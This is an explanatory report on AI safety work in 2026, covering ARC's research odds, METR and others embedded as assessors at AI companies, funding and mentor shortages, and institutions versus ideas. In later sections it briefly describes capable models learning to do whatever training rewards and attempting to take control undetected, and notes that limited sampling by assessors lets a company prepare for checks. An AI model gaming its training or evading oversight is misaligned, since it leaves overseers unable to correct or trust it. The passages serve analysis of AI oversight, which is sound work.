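ARC's plan depends on every computational process having a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also depends on these explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour itself, which he thinks is less likely than not. Developers find a model's abilities through an automatic search for better settings, and ARC hopes a similar search could find the explanations. Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding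 out within 6 to 12 months.

Even this programme needs engineers and managers. ARC is hiring an automation lead to build better AI tools for its researchers and to get access to models and compute. It is also hiring a chief of staff to do most of the hiring, operations and other work that would otherwise fall to Christiano.

If engineering takes up a fifth of ARC's work, making it ten times faster would make the whole only 1.2 times faster. If Christiano would otherwise spend half his time on management, and the chief of staff takes over four fifths of that, his research time would rise from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. On these invented figures, the chief of staff speeds up his research more than the engineering tools do. Agents that can prove theorems could also help with the thinking, but somebody still has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

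### Access for outside assessors

Independent researchers can't check a company's most advanced systems without its permission. Before METR had staff inside Anthropic, it reviewed the company's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence is useful, but an evaluator who has to ask for everything can easily miss something nobody thought to mention.

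METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw written reasoning, which companies often withhold. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have internal tools, company equipment and workspace.

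OpenAI followed in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The arrangements differ in what assessors can see and what they can publish:

| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, from February | Most capable internal models and raw written reasoning | METR said no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it |
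| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people with internal tools, equipment and workspace | Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on hidden evidence. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) said that the company wouldn't be able to silence its evaluators, which is truer of their conclusions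 than of their evidence.

Much of the evidence behind METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is redacted, so readers can't examine it. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently if they had seen it.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) explains why this is hard to settle. Information about how a model works may be both a valuable trade secret and essential for judging the model's risks. AI companies fear that assessors could carry secrets to a rival. In negotiations, they discussed having employees watch the assessors and barring assessors from working at two companies at once.

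Such a bar would make staffing harder. Putting six assessors in each of four companies would take 24 people, whereas a team that could move between companies might be smaller. Six people also can't check everything at even one company. Together they work about 240 hours a week, less than a third of the time needed to review the alarms from the one monitor in the earlier example. They therefore have to check samples, and a company that knows what they tend to sample could prepare for it.

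Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to the industry to be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

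Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Funders could pay for more assessors and support several organisations, so that each one's social ties matter less. But giving the assessors a right to stay would take a law, or at least a contract that the company couldn't easily cancel.

### Money, people and projects

Transformer counted about 600 full-time researchers on catastrophic risks in 2025, which gives a rough idea of how small the field is. In a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens found technical safety research considerably better funded than policy work. A quick estimate put funding for turning research into laws and public support at less than a tenth of funding for the research itself. Dickens also cites a count based on LinkedIn profiles that found three times as many governance researchers as advocates.

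Far more money may be coming for safety research. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Reuters reports that AI companies are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars. At that valuation, that 5% would be worth $50 billion. If the fund gave 1% of that to safety research each year, it would provide $500 million, or more than $800,000 for each of the 600 researchers.

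The field probably couldn't spend that money well straight away. *Industrializing a small field* cites an analysis by Boyd Kane, which found that research fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants because they don't have enough mentors. Suppose 20 mentors can each take three fellows, and 1,200 qualified people apply. Raising the fellows' pay wouldn't add any places, but ten more mentors would add 30. Kane suggests offering bounties for research instead, which would let people start without a mentor, although somebody would still have to judge their work.

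*Industrializing a small field* criticizes funders for waiting for applications and proposes that they approach established academics and offer to pay whole research groups to change direction. For example, researchers working on how to verify AI agreements use a framework that the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed for dealing with people who cheat only if they think they won't get caught. According to the essay, there is no public sign that any AI safety funder has asked them to continue that work. A senior academic can bring students and collaborators along, so recruiting one might also ease the shortage of mentors.

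Spending new money also requires projects that are ready to start. *Why We Need More Shovel-Ready AI Notkilleveryoneism Megaproject Proposals* ("notkilleveryoneism" means preventing AI from killing everyone) predicts that if government funding rose suddenly, the field would have too few good proposals. Politicians might vote for a vaguely defined "moonshot" and then give the money to whoever had the most polished plan. The essay recommends writing proposals in advance, with named people who could begin the first stage within weeks.

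Its author admits to having no experience of writing such a proposal, which illustrates the shortage. One reader suggested using temporary AI systems to inspect rival companies' computers and report only whether they had used forbidden techniques. Before a funder could start this project, someone would have to define the forbidden techniques, show that the systems couldn't leak secrets, and find two companies willing to try it.

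Hobbhahn's proposed $2.5 million test of monitor training comes much closer. Writing more plans like this one would be a good use of experienced researchers' time, even if the funding arrives later than people expect.

### Institutions or ideas?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that alignment progress depends mainly on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold back automated alignment more than a lack of intelligence does. It criticises what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment, which is that a shortage of capable researchers holds alignment back, so better AI will speed up the work as the risks grow. Based on this claim, some forecasters expect most alignment research to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

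The claim fits much of what has happened. OpenAI's Superalignment team had talented people but couldn't get the chips it asked for. METR's staff can analyse evidence that they aren't allowed to publish. If a company needs a year to arrange secure access, hire reviewers and connect its monitors, a six-month critical period will end before the company is ready.

In the earlier example, the time people had for checking limited the usable AI research to 500 researcher-years. Doubling the AI systems' output would not raise that total, but doubling the number of reviewers would raise it to 1,000. *Automation collapse* gives a reason to expect this limit to persist. If people validate AI-made alignment methods by testing them, they still have to establish that the methods are safe, much as they would for human-made methods.

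AI can remove some institutional barriers. Anthropic, for example, automated work that had required hundreds of bounty hunters. AI could also draft proposals and help train new researchers. But it can't give itself permission to inspect a rival's models, and a company would be foolish to let it approve its own safety assessment. The paper's argument is strongest for work that requires someone to grant authority or accept responsibility.

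Others think the outcome will depend on ideas researchers don't yet have. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. They might all fail together if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the training, and people lose the ability to recognise an attempt to take control. Good institutions could detect the problem and slow development, but Christiano expects that to add months or years, not decades. Another approach would then be needed, and he wants people to start looking for it now.

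He also thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that AI will take over anyway because developers apply them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's.

Suppose existing methods break down in 25% of cases, and half of those cases end in an AI takeover. Suppose also that bad implementation causes a takeover in 15% of the remaining cases. The total risk is then about 24%, split almost equally between missing ideas and bad implementation. Halving the implementation failures would cut the risk by nearly six percentage points. A theory programme with a 10% chance of preventing every takeover caused by missing ideas would cut it by a little over one point. Christiano's own estimate for ARC is even smaller, a reduction from perhaps 20% to 19.6%.

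That could still be well worth the effort, because a theory group might need only a few dozen people, while better implementation would require changes at every leading company. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction about Anthropic. He thinks the company could succeed by fixing some of its operations if safety mainly needs operational excellence and people who care about the outcome, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

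The two views agree more than they seem to about when to prepare. Christiano expects any extra time to be chaotic, with people too busy with immediate threats to start ambitious research from scratch. He also thinks AI's conceptual work may still be "slop" at that point. If he is right, a new idea will be much more useful when a team already exists to understand it, test it and persuade a company to adopt it.
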